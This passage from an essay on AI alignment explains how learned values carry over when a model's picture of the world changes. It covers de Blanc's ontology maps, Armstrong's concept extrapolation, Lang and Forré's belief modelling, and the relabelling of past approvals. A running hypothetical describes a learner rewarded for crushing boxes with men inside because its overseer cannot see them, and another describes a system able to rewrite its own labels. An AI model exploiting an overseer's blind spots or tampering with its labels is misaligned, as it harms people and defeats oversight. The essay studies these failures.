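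De Blanc finds φ by comparing how the two models behave, using a reverse map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Suppose the agent moves left. If it translates its new state into the old ontology, predicts the result there, and translates the prediction back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts the maps to minimize the mismatch.

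In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and see when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map was as follows, with values rounded.

| New position | Old position it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old position 3 |
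|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Half 2, half 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, which seems the natural answer. The last column applies the same map to a different goal. The new middle position gets half the value because nothing in the old ontology matches it exactly.

The method works less well in the press example. The overseer that knows only boxes values a flattened box at 1 and an untouched one at 0. Because φ can only mix old states, every new state gets an average of old values, between 0 and 1. No new state can therefore be valued below the worst old one, and a value of −999 is impossible. The state "flattened box with a dead man inside" most resembles "flattened box", so it gets a value near 1.

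At the second plant, sleeping and waking men both correspond to the old state "man", so the map protects the sleeping man. The earlier judge could not tell mannequins from men, so mannequins would probably correspond to "man" too, and the map would forbid crushing them. In all three cases the method gives the same result as letting the earlier verdict stand.

de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and large ones would take too much computing power. He wanted to start a discussion of the problem, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

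### When several extensions fit

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains that a concept can have more than one reasonable extension, which a single map would hide. He calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" when they are extended to the new situation. Sometimes only one extension is reasonable; a repainted car is still a car. But the everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the way heat feels to us.

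One of his examples is an AI system that learns from labelled pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the system could be learning to recognise either the expression or the word, and both rules would fit every label. If the system later becomes able to change the words, it can write "happy" on a sad face, and the two rules give opposite answers. More pictures of the original kind would not distinguish the rules, because the word and the expression always agree in them.

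Armstrong's simpler example uses pictures with one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are 0 or both are 1, and the label gives their shared value. A picture with a 0 above a 1 has no clear label, because the system could have learned to read either digit. It could also have learned to look only at the upper left curve of one of them. There are hundreds of such rules, but unlabelled pictures can show which differences are worth considering. If many of these pictures have a 0 above a 1, the rules to compare are reading the top digit and reading the bottom digit.

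Armstrong wants a system that notices when such features stop occurring together and offers several candidate goals. Somebody then has to choose between them, because the unlabelled pictures show which rules now give different answers but not which rule people meant.

Suppose every box the earlier judge approved crushing was empty. "Crush boxes" and "crush empty boxes" then fit its approvals equally well. When the learner finds a box with a man inside, it can present both rules to the overseer. An overseer that knows what a man is will choose the second, but one that knows only boxes will see no difference between them. If some of the approved boxes did hold men, "crush boxes" fits the record better, although it is the worse rule.

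People do sometimes extend their values well. Armstrong's favourite example is the statement that all men are created equal, which led over time to votes for women. Its writers did not mean this, and a strict reading of their intentions would have ruled it out, but he sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of the statement. The later verdict also improved on the earlier one by following a value that the earlier one already expressed.

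Armstrong does not think any theory guarantees that this will work, or that it must fail. On AXRP, he also said he strongly believes, though he has not proved it, that a system with a good model of the world would find the intended meaning fairly easily. A system that trains on videos of happy people may conclude that its goal is to make such videos, which fits the data perfectly. The goal "make people happy" fits slightly less well, but far better than a random goal such as moving the moons of Jupiter, so he expects it to be among the leading candidates once somebody rules out the videos.

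### Modelling what the judge believed

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes to use the judge's mistaken beliefs to recover its values. They represent what happened as a list of features, λ, and what the person believed happened as another list, ε. The person's values are a list of weights, R, one for each feature. Then

rating = ε · R
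true value = λ · R

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. An ordinary reward model connects the rating to what happened. Lang and Forré connect it to what the person thought happened, work out R, and then apply R to the facts.

When the beliefs are known, this can take very little feedback. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. The story she rated −3 contains one unit each of rule-breaking and moral lessons, so her weights for those two features must add up to −3. The other stories supply three more equations, and solving all four gives weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

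The same calculation works for an overseer at the press that knows what a man is but sometimes fails to notice one. The features are a flattened box and a dead man. When the overseer believes a crushed box was empty, ε is (1, 0) and the rating is 1, so a flattened box has a weight of 1. When it notices a man, ε is (1, 1) and the rating is −999, so a man's death has a weight of −1,000. If it overlooks a man and rates the crushing at 1, the facts are still λ = (1, 1), so the true value is −999. The developers can then correct the approval without asking the overseer again.

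Lang and Forré prove that this works if the beliefs the person forms are varied enough. More exactly, it is sufficient that the feature list of everything that could happen is a weighted sum of the lists the person believed:

λ = z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + z₃ε₃ + …

The person must at least sometimes believe that each kind of harm is present. Otherwise, some change to R may alter the true value of an outcome without changing any rating, and no amount of feedback can rule that change out.

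For the overseer that knows only boxes, ε is (1, 0) at every crushing and the rating is always 1. The weight of a flattened box must therefore be 1, but the weight of a man's death could be −1,000, 0 or +1,000, so the ratings fit both an overseer that would be horrified by the death and one that would be delighted. Outside knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. If we already knew that Alice's weight for scariness was the exact opposite of her weight for moral lessons, three of her stories would be enough. At the press, we would already have to know how the overseer would feel about men, which is what the developers were trying to find out.

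Nobody can list every feature that matters to a person, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large model's internal activity instead. They also need a second version of the model with the same blind spots as the person, and they suggest options such as an earlier checkpoint. The developers would find weights that predict the person's ratings from the earlier checkpoint's activity, then apply those weights to the activity of the later model, which represents more of what happened.

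This uses the earlier checkpoint differently than Hubinger's proposal does. The checkpoint never has to judge the later model, and its ignorance is an advantage because it stands in for the person's. But the weights must mean the same thing in both checkpoints, and a model's features can change a good deal during training. The checkpoint also can't be too ignorant. If it never responds to anything like a man, the weights it produces may not reflect any concern for him.

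Lang and Forré call matching the person's blind spots the most speculative part of their proposal, and they did not test it experimentally. Christiano raises a broader doubt, that inferring values that can guide superhuman performance would require understanding how people make mistakes. He thinks this would be very hard even with unlimited data.

### Revising past approvals

M₁₁ has already learned from thousands of approvals, whichever rule the developers choose for box 41. A veto would stop it from crushing that box but leave it as likely to crush occupied boxes as before. M₆, the judge, learned from some of the same approvals, so the developers may need to correct it as well.

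*Which of these five AI alignment research projects ideas are no good?* describes an overseer that gives a new rating inconsistent with its earlier ones. If the new rating reflects what the overseer really prefers, the proper fix is to revise the earlier ratings, but by then they have already changed the learner. Developers could save every action, rating and checkpoint, then repeat the training with the revised ratings. According to the post, this is not straightforward with large models and so much training data.

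Relabelling reverses the incentive. Under the original ratings, the learner earned 500 points for crushing everything and 499 for sparing the man. If the developers change the rating for crushing him from +1 to −999, crushing everything earns −500 and sparing him still earns 499. A reward model that learned from the old ratings needs the same correction, or it will keep rewarding the deaths.

The developers also have to find the ratings that were wrong. Suppose they have records of a million crushings, 2,000 of them of occupied boxes, and M₁₁ recognises 95 per cent of the occupied boxes but wrongly marks 1 per cent of the empty ones. It will mark 1,900 occupied boxes and 9,980 empty ones. If the developers gave every marked crushing a rating of −999, about 84 per cent of those ratings would be wrong, and the learner might learn to avoid harmless boxes that resemble them. The developers could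 check the marked records by hand. If they can't, a rating of about −159 would reflect the 16 per cent chance that each marked box held a man.

A mistaken revision could do more damage than a single mistaken verdict. If the developers at the second plant accepted the later model's view of sleeping men and relabelled their records to match, they would remove the evidence that an earlier judge had objected and teach the next learner to kill sleepers. They should therefore keep the original ratings alongside the new ones. They could also record what the judge believed when it gave each rating, such as "flattens one box, nobody inside". If someone later finds that a man was inside, the developers can then tell that the approval depended on a false belief.
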